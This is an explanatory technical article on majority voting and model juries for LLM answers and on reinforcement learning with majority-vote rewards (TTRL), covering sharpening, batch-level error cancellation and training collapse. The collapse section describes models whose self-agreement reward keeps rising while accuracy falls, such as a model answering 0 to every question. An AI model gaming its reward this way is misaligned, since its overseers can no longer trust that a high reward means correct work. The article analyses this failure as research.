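None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, a plain majority raised GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% and Qwen3-32B from 74.8% to 77.0%, but left the other three models' accuracy unchanged. On the forecasting questions, every rule scored about as well as chance. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, majority votes of individual models were right only 9% to 29% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing the surprisingly popular rule gave 80% accuracy on these questions.

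These results are weaker evidence against voting than they appear. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points, so the experiment could easily miss a gain like the 4 points that Wang and colleagues found for PaLM-540B on BoolQ. Humanity's Last Exam also excludes questions that leading models answered correctly when it was made, so low scores on it are partly a result of how the questions were selected. Selection has the opposite effect on some mathematics datasets, where filters that keep problems with a correct majority answer raise the score.

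On Com2Sense, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy appears to fall from 62.5% for single samples to 38.9% for the majority vote. If both figures describe the same samples, then on the questions where the majority was wrong, an average of at least 39% of the votes must have been right. With votes that close, the majority answer should often change when the temperature changes, but across models it changed in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases. The drop seems more likely to come from a difference in prompts or scoring than from voting.

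The prompts also differed from those in the original work on self-consistency. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for "just YES or NO", while Wang and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning first, so different samples could reach the answer by different routes.

A further experiment tested whether models share habits even when a question has no correct answer. The team gave the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each. Different models still tended to make the same choices, with agreement as high as 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa already corrects for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so the models must have responded in similar ways to something in the strings. Models therefore have tendencies in common beyond shared knowledge, although the experiment didn't measure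 how much these tendencies matter on a question that the models can work out.

### Voting in mathematics without a verifier

Voting fails on these benchmarks but works on AIME. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain the difference by saying that "Aggregation succeeds in math because verifiers can filter out wrong answers". The public summary of *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper that makes much the same argument, also says voting can work well in mathematics and programming because answers can be checked.

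Majority voting, or self-consistency, works without a verifier. The program counts the answers and returns the most frequent one, and researchers use the answer key only afterwards, to measure accuracy. Voting raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT by 14 points and DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA by nearly 10 points.

The paper's mathematics experiment supports the same conclusion. The team drew 200 samples on each of 128 MATH problems and 128 AIME problems. On MATH, the most frequent answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of problems, depending on the model, so it was right on at least 74% without a verifier. On AIME, it was wrong on 3.9% to 75.8%.

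On problems where the most frequent answer was wrong, the team found that this answer made up 65–87% of all wrong responses on MATH and 20–63% on AIME. So a large share of errors can coincide even when many answers are possible. But these figures come only from problems that the vote got wrong, where many samples must have shared a wrong answer, so they don't measure how concentrated errors are on a typical problem.

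Verifiers matter for a different method, in which a program samples many solutions and uses a verifier to pick out a correct one. This method can succeed even when the correct answer appears only once. On Ma and Zhang's 150 contest problems, the 16-sample vote was right 78.4% of the time, while the correct answer appeared somewhere among the samples 87.7% of the time. A perfect verifier could have recovered those nine points. When the vote was wrong, however, the correct answer was missing from the samples in 57% of cases, and a verifier could not have helped. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues are right on this point.

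Voting plausibly does better on AIME than on BoolQ because wrong answers can vary more. Unique answers and ease of comparison don't explain the difference, since BoolQ questions also have unique answers and a yes and a no are as easy to compare as two integers. With only two options, all the wrong votes land on the same answer. This is a disadvantage of yes-or-no questions, although their votes are the simplest to count and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting for voting. If a model is right 30% of the time, the correct answer can win an AIME vote when the mistakes are spread across many answers, but it can never reliably win a yes-or-no vote. Voting also fails to help when the models have no information about how a future event will turn out, because the right answer then has no lead for a vote to amplify.

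### Juries of different models

Models from other developers may not share a mistake that one model keeps making. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this with four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Self-consistency chose the most frequent answer among the 12. For the jury, each of the four models solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and a program chose the candidate whose answer matched the most jurors' answers.

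The jury beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks. It scored 56.7% against 36.7% on AIME 2024, 72.6% against 65.4% on a set of 674 olympiad problems, and 96.6% against 95.2% on MATH-500. On GPQA the gain, from 33.3% to 35.9%, was too small to distinguish from chance. Liu also measured how strongly the voters' errors were correlated, on a scale from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (the voters always fail on the same questions). The average was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different developers, so using different developers reduces the overlap but leaves much of it in place.

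A formula in the paper shows what the remaining correlation costs. Let $M$ be the number of jurors, $a$ their average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation of their errors and $s$ the probability that a wrong juror gives the most common wrong answer. The probability that the whole jury agrees on one wrong answer is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

The product is the probability that all $M$ jurors are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all give the same wrong answer. Suppose four jurors are each right 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, $k$ is 1 and the product becomes 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 19%. If the most common wrong answer makes up half of all wrong answers, the jury is unanimous and wrong on about 1.2% of questions. If it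 makes up nine tenths, this rises to 12.5%. These errors can't be detected from the votes alone, because the jurors all agree.

Liu found no such cases on the AIME problems, but rates of 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on the science test GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question. He describes the rate as near zero in mathematics and higher in science, but the rate on the olympiad problems was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA.

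Of the six GPQA cases, two were correct answers in a format that the grading program didn't recognise. In the other four, the models had made the same mistake for the same reason. One question asked for an enthalpy of formation, a measure of the energy involved in making a compound. All four models gave 1,900 kilojoules per mole, the usual unit in textbooks, while the reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Ding likewise found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options on GPQA more often than expected by chance. Competing developers train on much of the same text, so a convention common in textbooks will reach all of their models.

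The size of the jury's advantage is also uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 17 points, although a paired comparison on the same problems clearly favoured the jury. Some of the advantage may come from adding stronger models. In a direct vote on AIME 2024, the four-model jury scored 70%, and removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to about 77%. To control for strength, Liu compared mixed juries with repeated samples from the same models, matched for average accuracy. The mixed juries did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA their advantage ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

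*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) set a harder standard by comparing each jury's vote with its best single member. Across 31,900 combinations of 30 models on MMLU-Pro, juries whose members shared more errors gained less from voting, even after accounting for the members' ability. This supports Liu's account of why juries help, but it doesn't mean that a jury will usually beat its best member.

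Ma and Zhang made the same comparison on contest mathematics and found no clear benefit from combining models. They kept one model's 16-sample vote unless at least five of eight samples from a second model agreed on a different answer. With Qwen3-30B as the second model, DeepSeek's R1-8B improved from 69.6% to 83.6%, but Qwen3-30B reached 84.2% by itself. Combinations of Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B didn't reliably beat Qwen3-30B alone either. Ma and Zhang advise using the more accurate model directly before adding a second one to correct a weaker model. Liu accepts that a jury of very unequal members won't beat its strongest member, but points out that we rarely know in advance which member is strongest. Finding out requires questions with gold labels, which label-free methods are meant to avoid.

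## Majority votes as a training reward

Voting doesn't change the model, so finding the majority answer takes dozens of samples on every question. Reinforcement learning can instead make the model more likely to give that answer in a single sample. During training, the most frequent answer serves as a pseudo-label, which is used in place of the gold label. The majority-vote reward is 1 for a solution whose answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

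### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo and colleagues named their version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the questions it will later be tested on, without seeing the answers.

1. Sample 64 solutions to a problem from the current model.
2. Extract the final answers and make the most frequent one the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the solutions, and reward each with 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
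4. Compute advantages and update the weights with GRPO, exactly as with gold labels.
5. Start again with the updated model, so that the next vote uses fresh samples.

Training on voted answers predates TTRL. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used votes to select some of a model's own solutions, then fine-tuned the model to imitate them. In that kind of training, the labels stay fixed as the model changes, whereas TTRL repeats the vote in every round.

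Wilson and colleagues measured how much it matters that the votes come from the current model. After 20 steps of training on votes, they relabelled the model's latest solutions with the original model's majority answers. These old labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (right on 33% of problems, compared with 35%). But the old labels moved the model only 63% as far in the direction that gold labels would have taken it, while fresh votes moved it 98% as far.

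The table gives the accuracy of a single sample, in percent, before and after TTRL. AMC is a set of 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, which are easier than AIME. Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
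| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small on GPQA's four-option science questions, and they depend on what the model could already do. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before training and none afterwards. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes raised its accuracy on MATH-500 almost as fast as training it on the same questions with the real answers. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others, so the model did more than memorise answers to its training questions.

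Other teams have also found gains, though often smaller. When Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL as a baseline in *TTVS*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by 10 points on MATH-500, compared with 18 in the original experiments. Wilson and colleagues collected six comparisons from other papers in which one model trained on fresh votes and another on gold labels. Training on votes produced between 55% and 100% of the gain from gold labels.

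On AMC, single-sample accuracy for the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of a 16-sample vote by the original model. Training therefore did more than teach the model to give its original majority answer every time, which could have raised single-sample accuracy only to that of the original vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote also rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on many problems.

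### Wrong labels and mostly right rewards

Zuo and colleagues explain part of this by noting that a wrong label still produces many correct rewards. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote gave the right answer on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those gold labels would have given.

Suppose the right answer is 12. Out of 16 samples, one gives 12, three give 15, and the other twelve are scattered across other wrong answers. The vote makes 15 the pseudo-label, so the three samples that gave 15 wrongly get a reward of 1, and the one that gave 12 wrongly gets 0. The twelve scattered answers correctly get 0, so 75% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

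This requires more than one possible wrong answer. If the majority answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, the only other answer is correct, so every sample gets the wrong reward.

But the 92% overstates how useful the rewards are. GRPO compares solutions within a group, and in the example the three solutions with the answer 15 have an advantage of +2.08, while all the others, including the correct one, have −0.48. The update on this problem therefore pushes the model towards 15, even though many zeros were assigned correctly. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex problems, so a vote systematically undervalues them. Wang and colleagues showed in their analysis of pseudo-labels that drawing more samples doesn't help in such cases. A wrong label does less damage when the errors are scattered, but this doesn't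 explain how the majority answer becomes correct.

### Sharpening

He et al. worked out what the majority-vote reward does to a single problem. They start from a standard reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

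This objective has a known best solution. Multiply the probability of each possible response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, $r$ is either 1 or 0. Responses that end in the majority answer are therefore multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, and all others by 1. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the update, its probability afterwards is

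$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

If $p = 0.4$ and $\beta = 1$, the factor is $e$, or about 2.72. The numerator is 1.09 and the denominator is 1.69, which gives $p' = 0.64$. A second round, with the updated model as the new reference, gives 0.83, and a third gives 0.93. Each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by $e$. Real training takes one small step per round instead of jumping to the best solution, so it moves in the same direction more slowly.

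The formula does not include the right answer. In question A of the earlier voting examples, the model gave the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, so training moves it towards giving the right answer every time. In question B, the model also gave the right answer 40% of the time, but it gave one wrong answer 45% of the time. Two idealised rounds of training raise that wrong answer's share to 69% and then 86%, and reduce the right answer's share to 23% and then 10%.

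He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same from round to round and every update makes it more probable. In the limit, the model produces only the solutions that led to that answer, in their original proportions. The team calls this process sharpening.

To see sharpening in practice, they chose 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, with 100 passes and eight samples per pass. They used a confidence reward instead of votes, though their theory covers both. After each pass, they checked the answer the model gives when it always takes the most probable token. Training changed whether this answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the answer stayed right or wrong as it had been before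 training, and the model became more certain.

### What happens to a second right answer

The same arithmetic applies to problems with more than one right answer. When asked for a prime between 20 and 30, the earlier model outputs 23 in half its samples, 29 in 30% and 27 in 20%. In a group of ten samples in those proportions, the five with the answer 23 have an advantage of +1 and the other five have −1. The reward therefore penalises the correct answer 29 as much as the incorrect 27.

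After two idealised rounds with $\beta = 1$, 88% of the model's samples are 23, 7% are 29 and 5% are 27. A single sample is now right 95% of the time, up from 80%, but 29, which is also a right answer, has almost disappeared. If 27 had been the most frequent answer, with 40%, the combined share of the two primes would have fallen from 60% to 17% in two rounds.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, tested this on four kinds of problem with known sets of valid answers:

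- **Causal graphs.** The model sees what happens when someone disturbs parts of a four-part system, and has to draw a diagram of causes that fits.
- **Block structures.** It sees a 3 × 3 grid from above and has to say how many blocks, up to three, stand on each occupied square.
- **Logical expressions.** It has to find a formula in two variables that fits some given inputs and outputs.
- **Number questions.** It has to name a number in some range with a certain property, such as being prime.

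The models were trained on one set of problems and tested on another. They were scored on accuracy and on recovery, the share of a problem's valid answers that appears in a fixed number of samples. The table compares training on majority votes with training on gold labels for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent. The gold-label method also gives rarer correct answers a larger reward.

| Task | Accuracy, votes | Recovery, votes | Accuracy, gold labels | Recovery, gold labels |
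|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 99.97 | 36.9 | 95.1 | 51.2 |
| Block structures | 99.9 | 9.1 | 99.8 | 27.8 |
| Logical expressions | 81.8 | 31.0 | 88.5 | 46.2 |
| Number questions | 66.0 | 34.4 | 82.8 | 68.2 |

On block structures, the model trained on votes was nearly always right and gave practically the same answer every time. A view from above can have up to 27 valid answers, and the model found 9% of the valid answers, which is about what it would find by giving one answer per problem. These problems were new, so the model had learned a general habit of settling on one answer. On the number questions, the model found fewer valid answers after vote training than before any training.

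The larger reward for rare answers accounts for part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues had the model check its own answers and gave every accepted answer the same reward, recovery on block structures was 10.4%. Adding a bonus for rarity raised it to 28.4%. So a reward for correctness alone can also leave a model with a narrow range of answers. But it treats all valid answers equally, whereas a majority-vote reward lowers the probability of every valid answer except the most common one.

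One attempted remedy, rewarding the two most frequent answers instead of one and adding a bonus for rarity, cut accuracy on the causal graphs from 99.97% to 19% because the second most frequent answer was often wrong. Counting answers can't distinguish a rare correct solution from a mistake.

High accuracy on the first two tasks shows that the majority-vote reward, like voting itself, doesn't need a unique answer. But training can also settle on wrong answers, as it did with a different model, Phi-4-mini, which ended with 10% accuracy on block structures. Whether the answer is unique matters when someone wants every valid answer, such as all the hypotheses that fit a set of observations.

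### Errors that cancel across a batch

Sharpening describes the effect of training on each problem separately, but every problem in a training batch changes the same weights, so training on some problems can affect accuracy on others. He and colleagues found such an effect when they used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems for which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the gold labels, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had gone up.

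Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation of how wrong votes can help. They found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution to the update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems caused the rest. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong labels can do harm if their errors add up.

An update changes billions of weights at once, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with billions of dimensions. Each problem contributes an arrow, and the update is their sum. If $B$ arrows have a typical length $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$, where 0 means that their directions are unrelated and 1 that they are identical, the length of the sum is

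$$s\sqrt{B\,(1 + (B-1)\rho)}.$$

The sum of 256 arrows of length 1 with unrelated directions has length 16. An alignment of only 0.022 raises this to about 41, and the advantage grows with batch size. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 between gold-label contributions on problems that Qwen3-4B-Base's vote got right. The errors, meaning the differences between the contribution from a vote and the contribution from the gold label, had an alignment of between 0.0002 and 0.0004, no more than with random rewards. Contributions from correct labels align, perhaps because careful working helps on many problems, while the mistakes behind different wrong answers have little to do with each other.

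#### Comparing votes with gold labels

Even gold-label updates point in somewhat different directions when they come from different problems, so the team needed a baseline for the comparison. They split the problems into two halves and computed the cosine between the gold-label updates from each half, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They then replaced the gold labels in one half with votes and computed the cosine again. If votes are as good a guide as gold labels, the cosine should stay the same.

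| Model | Gold and gold | Votes and gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The last column estimates the cosine between the average vote update and the average gold-label update, after removing the noise that comes from using a limited number of problems. These estimates can exceed 1, even though a true cosine can't. All five are consistent with 1, but the intervals for the Llama models also include values several per cent below it.

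These figures cover only problems the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, because gold labels produce no update on the others. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this left 164 of 256 problems. Votes do produce an update on problems the model never solves, where every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. When the team included all 256 problems, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still consistent with 1, but the part of the vote update that pointed away from the gold direction grew from 43% to 75% of the length of the gold-label update.

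#### Random flips and a shared rule

In a second test, Wilson and colleagues deliberately corrupted the gold rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they flipped each reward at random with a probability of up to 30%, the corrected cosine stayed at about 1. This is because a reward $r$ that is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$ becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$ on average. Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks, to 40% of its original length when $\varepsilon$ is 30%.

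Then they flipped the same share of rewards by a rule, taking the reward of 1 from the longest correct solutions and giving it to the shortest wrong ones. The corrected cosine fell to 0.77 with 10% of rewards flipped and to 0.29 with 20%. At about 30% it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction. The rule introduced the same bias toward shorter solutions in every problem, so a larger batch only reinforced it.

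#### Where gold labels stay ahead

Training on votes and training on gold labels can produce different models even when their updates agree at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward and tested it on MATH-500. Single-sample accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. But the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. Much of the single-sample gain from vote training came from making single samples agree with the majority, as the sharpening theory predicts.

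Some majority answers did improve, however. Among the 134 hardest problems, which the model had hardly seen in training, the majority was wrong on 66 before training and became right on 13 of them. It went from right to wrong on 3 of the other 68. Drawing new samples from the same model would have corrected only about 7% of the wrong majorities, compared with the 20% observed. So training on the votes for some problems can correct the majority on others, which is how TTRL can become more accurate than the original vote.

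This explanation fits TTRL's most striking result less well. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Zuo and colleagues trained on them for 80 passes. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common direction outweighs the parts specific to each problem only in batches of more than about 37 to 66 problems, depending on the model. They also expect errors to accumulate when training repeats problems, and they found that errors from different steps aligned slightly even over nine steps with new problems. However, He and colleagues saw stable training on small sets and a later fall in accuracy on large ones, so neither account yet explains all the results.

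### Errors that favour one style

If errors cancel because each is specific to its problem, votes should be a less reliable reward where mistakes have something in common. Mistakes can have something in common in mathematics and science too. On the GPQA question about the energy needed to form a compound, several models gave the answer in the unit that textbooks normally use. A model with that habit would make the same mistake on many questions, and the errors would push training in one direction instead of cancelling.

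Open-ended tasks make this much more likely. Suppose a program rewards the essay that most resembles the model's other essays on the same subject. Whatever the subject, the winning essay will tend to have the model's usual length, structure and phrasing. If these aren't what makes an essay good, the reward contains the same error on every prompt, as in the experiment with short solutions. A larger batch wouldn't remove this error, and the reward could do harm even if it picked the better essay most of the time.

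Wilson and colleagues measured several rewards that favour one kind of response, all on mathematics problems. A reward for length alone gave a corrected cosine of −0.42, while a reward model trained to imitate human preferences gave 0.98, slightly but measurably below 1. So whether a shared preference is a serious problem depends on how closely the preferred style correlates with correctness. The team could measure this because they had gold labels for the mathematics problems. Making the same measurement for essays would require first deciding which essays are better.

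On this account, whether the answer is unique matters less than whether mistakes on different problems resemble one another. Training on votes could be safer with varied construction problems, each with many valid answers, than with unique-answer questions where one misconception is widespread.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models, notably from the Qwen family, get better at mathematics even when the rewards are random or otherwise unrelated to correctness. A rise in accuracy after training on votes therefore may not mean that the votes were informative. Wilson and colleagues name this finding as a limitation of their work, since they ran their training experiments on a Qwen model.

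Their calculation can't explain such gains, because a random reward doesn't push the model in any consistent direction, so its updates should cancel out. But the calculation leaves out GRPO's cap on how far a token's probability can change in one update, which may explain the gains. Whatever the mechanism, these models must already have had abilities that their initial scores didn't reflect and that almost any training brought out.

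Some of the hidden ability may just be finishing a solution and presenting the answer properly. When Wilson and colleagues began training Qwen3-4B-Base on gold labels, a program could extract an answer from only 67% of its solutions. Eight training steps later, it could extract one from 84%, although the share of problems where the majority answer was correct rose only from 34.4% to 34.8%.

The TTRL results show similar signs. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium ones, which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical skill. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. TTRL cut the average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on these problems to 71%. The untrained model had probably been reaching the token limit before it finished, or continuing to write after it had answered.

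In tests by Bai and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 13.1% to 22.2% on GPQA. Random guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so the whole gain could come from giving a readable answer more often.

Results from other model families are more persuasive. Zuo and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* as a reason for testing widely. On MATH-500, they found gains of 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 points each for Mistral-Nemo and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. These gains can't be peculiar to Qwen, though better formatting could still contribute.

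Researchers would need to train the same model for the same number of steps with random rewards to find out how much the votes themselves add. This control matters most for the experiment on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, because it used a Qwen model and almost none of its labels were right. The improvement on other problems might have come from useful information in the wrong votes, or from training that helps Qwen models regardless of the reward.

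## Collapse: agreement that no longer tracks accuracy

A model that trains on its own votes can improve for hundreds of steps and then get much worse. For example, Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with the majority-vote reward. At step 846, the model was given a question about how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration. It correctly worked out 0.2 moles, or 68.4 grams, but gave its final answer as 0. On another question, about the top speed of a wheel given its driving torque and friction, the model derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every sample for both questions gave 0 as the final answer, so they all earned the full reward.

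Collapse is when a label-free reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls. It can happen even when every question has a unique answer that the model can find, as in these two cases. The program that computes the reward compares a question's samples only with one another, so a model that answers 0 to everything scores as well as one that gets everything right. Once all the samples agree, their advantages are zero, so nothing pushes the model back towards 68.4.

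*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also calls sharpening "model collapse", but sharpening alone doesn't explain why unrelated questions end up with the same answer. It can lock in a mistake, but each question would keep its own most likely answer. For the answers to converge, training on some questions must change the answers to others.

### What happens during training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration of this collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on AIME and AMC problems outside those collections. With the MATH problems and 919 old AIME problems, majority votes worked about as well as gold labels. The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,000 problems, mostly from a competition-training website. Here accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold labels, but it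 peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on gold labels kept improving. Training with votes on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar fall.

As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model's output probabilities moved abruptly away from those of the original model. Its solutions turned into nearly random tokens followed by an answer that hardly depended on the question. Rahman's model still reasoned sensibly before answering 0. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it does nothing to preserve the reasoning that precedes it.

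He and colleagues then tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, and early in training, learning from majority votes matched or beat learning from gold labels on three benchmarks. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the update batch size and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even a combination of the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

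The starting model strongly affects whether and when training collapses. In the same team's runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a model of the same size that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions still received mostly correct rewards at the end. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to estimate, with little compute, how much a model would gain from training on gold labels. The two were strongly correlated across seven models. The measure requires an answer key, although they list it as needing no gold labels, because they define collapse as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards drops below 1%.

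Rahman and colleagues found voting similarly fragile with 1,024 training problems. Only a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining improved reliably, in both mathematics and science. In another experiment, the team used fixed labels, replacing the gold answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models, including the general ones, kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. The remaining correct labels must have helped, and it probably also helped that a fixed label can't change to 0 when the model starts answering 0.

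### Why large training sets fail

He and colleagues drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Their most surprising result was that training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but accuracy collapsed with 512 or more. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave the same result for 32 and 512 problems.

Too much repetition can't be the cause of the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. He et al. suggest that a small set lets the model memorise answers to individual problems without changing its general behaviour. This is supported by their finding that after 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

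*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Some of a model's parameters mainly affect its answer to one problem, while others push its answers to all problems in the same direction, for example by making the number 0 more likely. Training changes the shared parameters at every step, but changes those specific to one problem only when that problem comes up.

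In the simplest version, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the model answers + to problem $i$, so that 0 means an even chance. Then

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, all the problems share $v$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect. If $p$ is the probability of + and three samples vote, the average push from training on one problem is proportional to $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$. It is positive when the model leans towards + and negative when it leans towards −. The log-odds then change at the rate

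$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\overline{F}$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening, which slows down as $N$ grows because each problem comes up less often. The second is the push through the shared parameter, and it doesn't slow down.

If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. But random sampling will eventually shift all the answers slightly towards one side, say +. Problems that lean towards + then push harder and those that lean towards − push less hard, so the shift grows. It keeps growing as long as the model gives its preferred answers less than about 79% of the time. Above that rate, a further shift weakens the push from the + problems and strengthens the push from the − problems, so the shift shrinks again.

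The outcome therefore depends on a race. If each problem becomes confident in its own answer quickly enough, the shared shift dies away. If there are too many problems, they stay undecided for so long that the shift overwhelms them. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}, \qquad G = \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random shift, $a$ is the model's initial log-odds in favour of its preferred answers, and $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$, reached at 79%. Collapse requires fewer problems when the shared parameter has a stronger effect or the model starts out less certain.

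For $\lambda = 0.1$ and a model that initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time, $G$ is 0.514. The numerator is about 2.64 in simulations, so the formula gives a critical number of 514, close to the 536 Ding found by simulating this case directly. Doubling $\lambda$ would cut the number to about a quarter, and raising the initial 62% to 69% would triple it. Simulated models that started above 79% never collapsed. The similarity between the threshold of 536 and the one He and colleagues found means little, because Ding chose the value of $\lambda$ and hasn't measured it in a language model.

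Ding's theory is consistent with the finding by Wilson and colleagues that errors cancel better in larger batches. Ding's $N$ is the number of problems in the whole training set, while Wilson and colleagues varied the number in a single update, which has only a small effect on Ding's threshold. Both accounts depend on problems sharing parameters. Sharing helps when the model learns careful working that is useful on many problems, and hurts when it learns an answer that it can give to all of them.

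#### The test on a small network

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that had to predict whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. After brief training with labels, its accuracy was 82% to 92%, depending on the version. It then trained only on majority votes among three samples.

Collapse became more likely as the number of training problems grew. In one version of the network, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. The collapsed networks gave the same answer to every input, so their accuracy fell to 50%.

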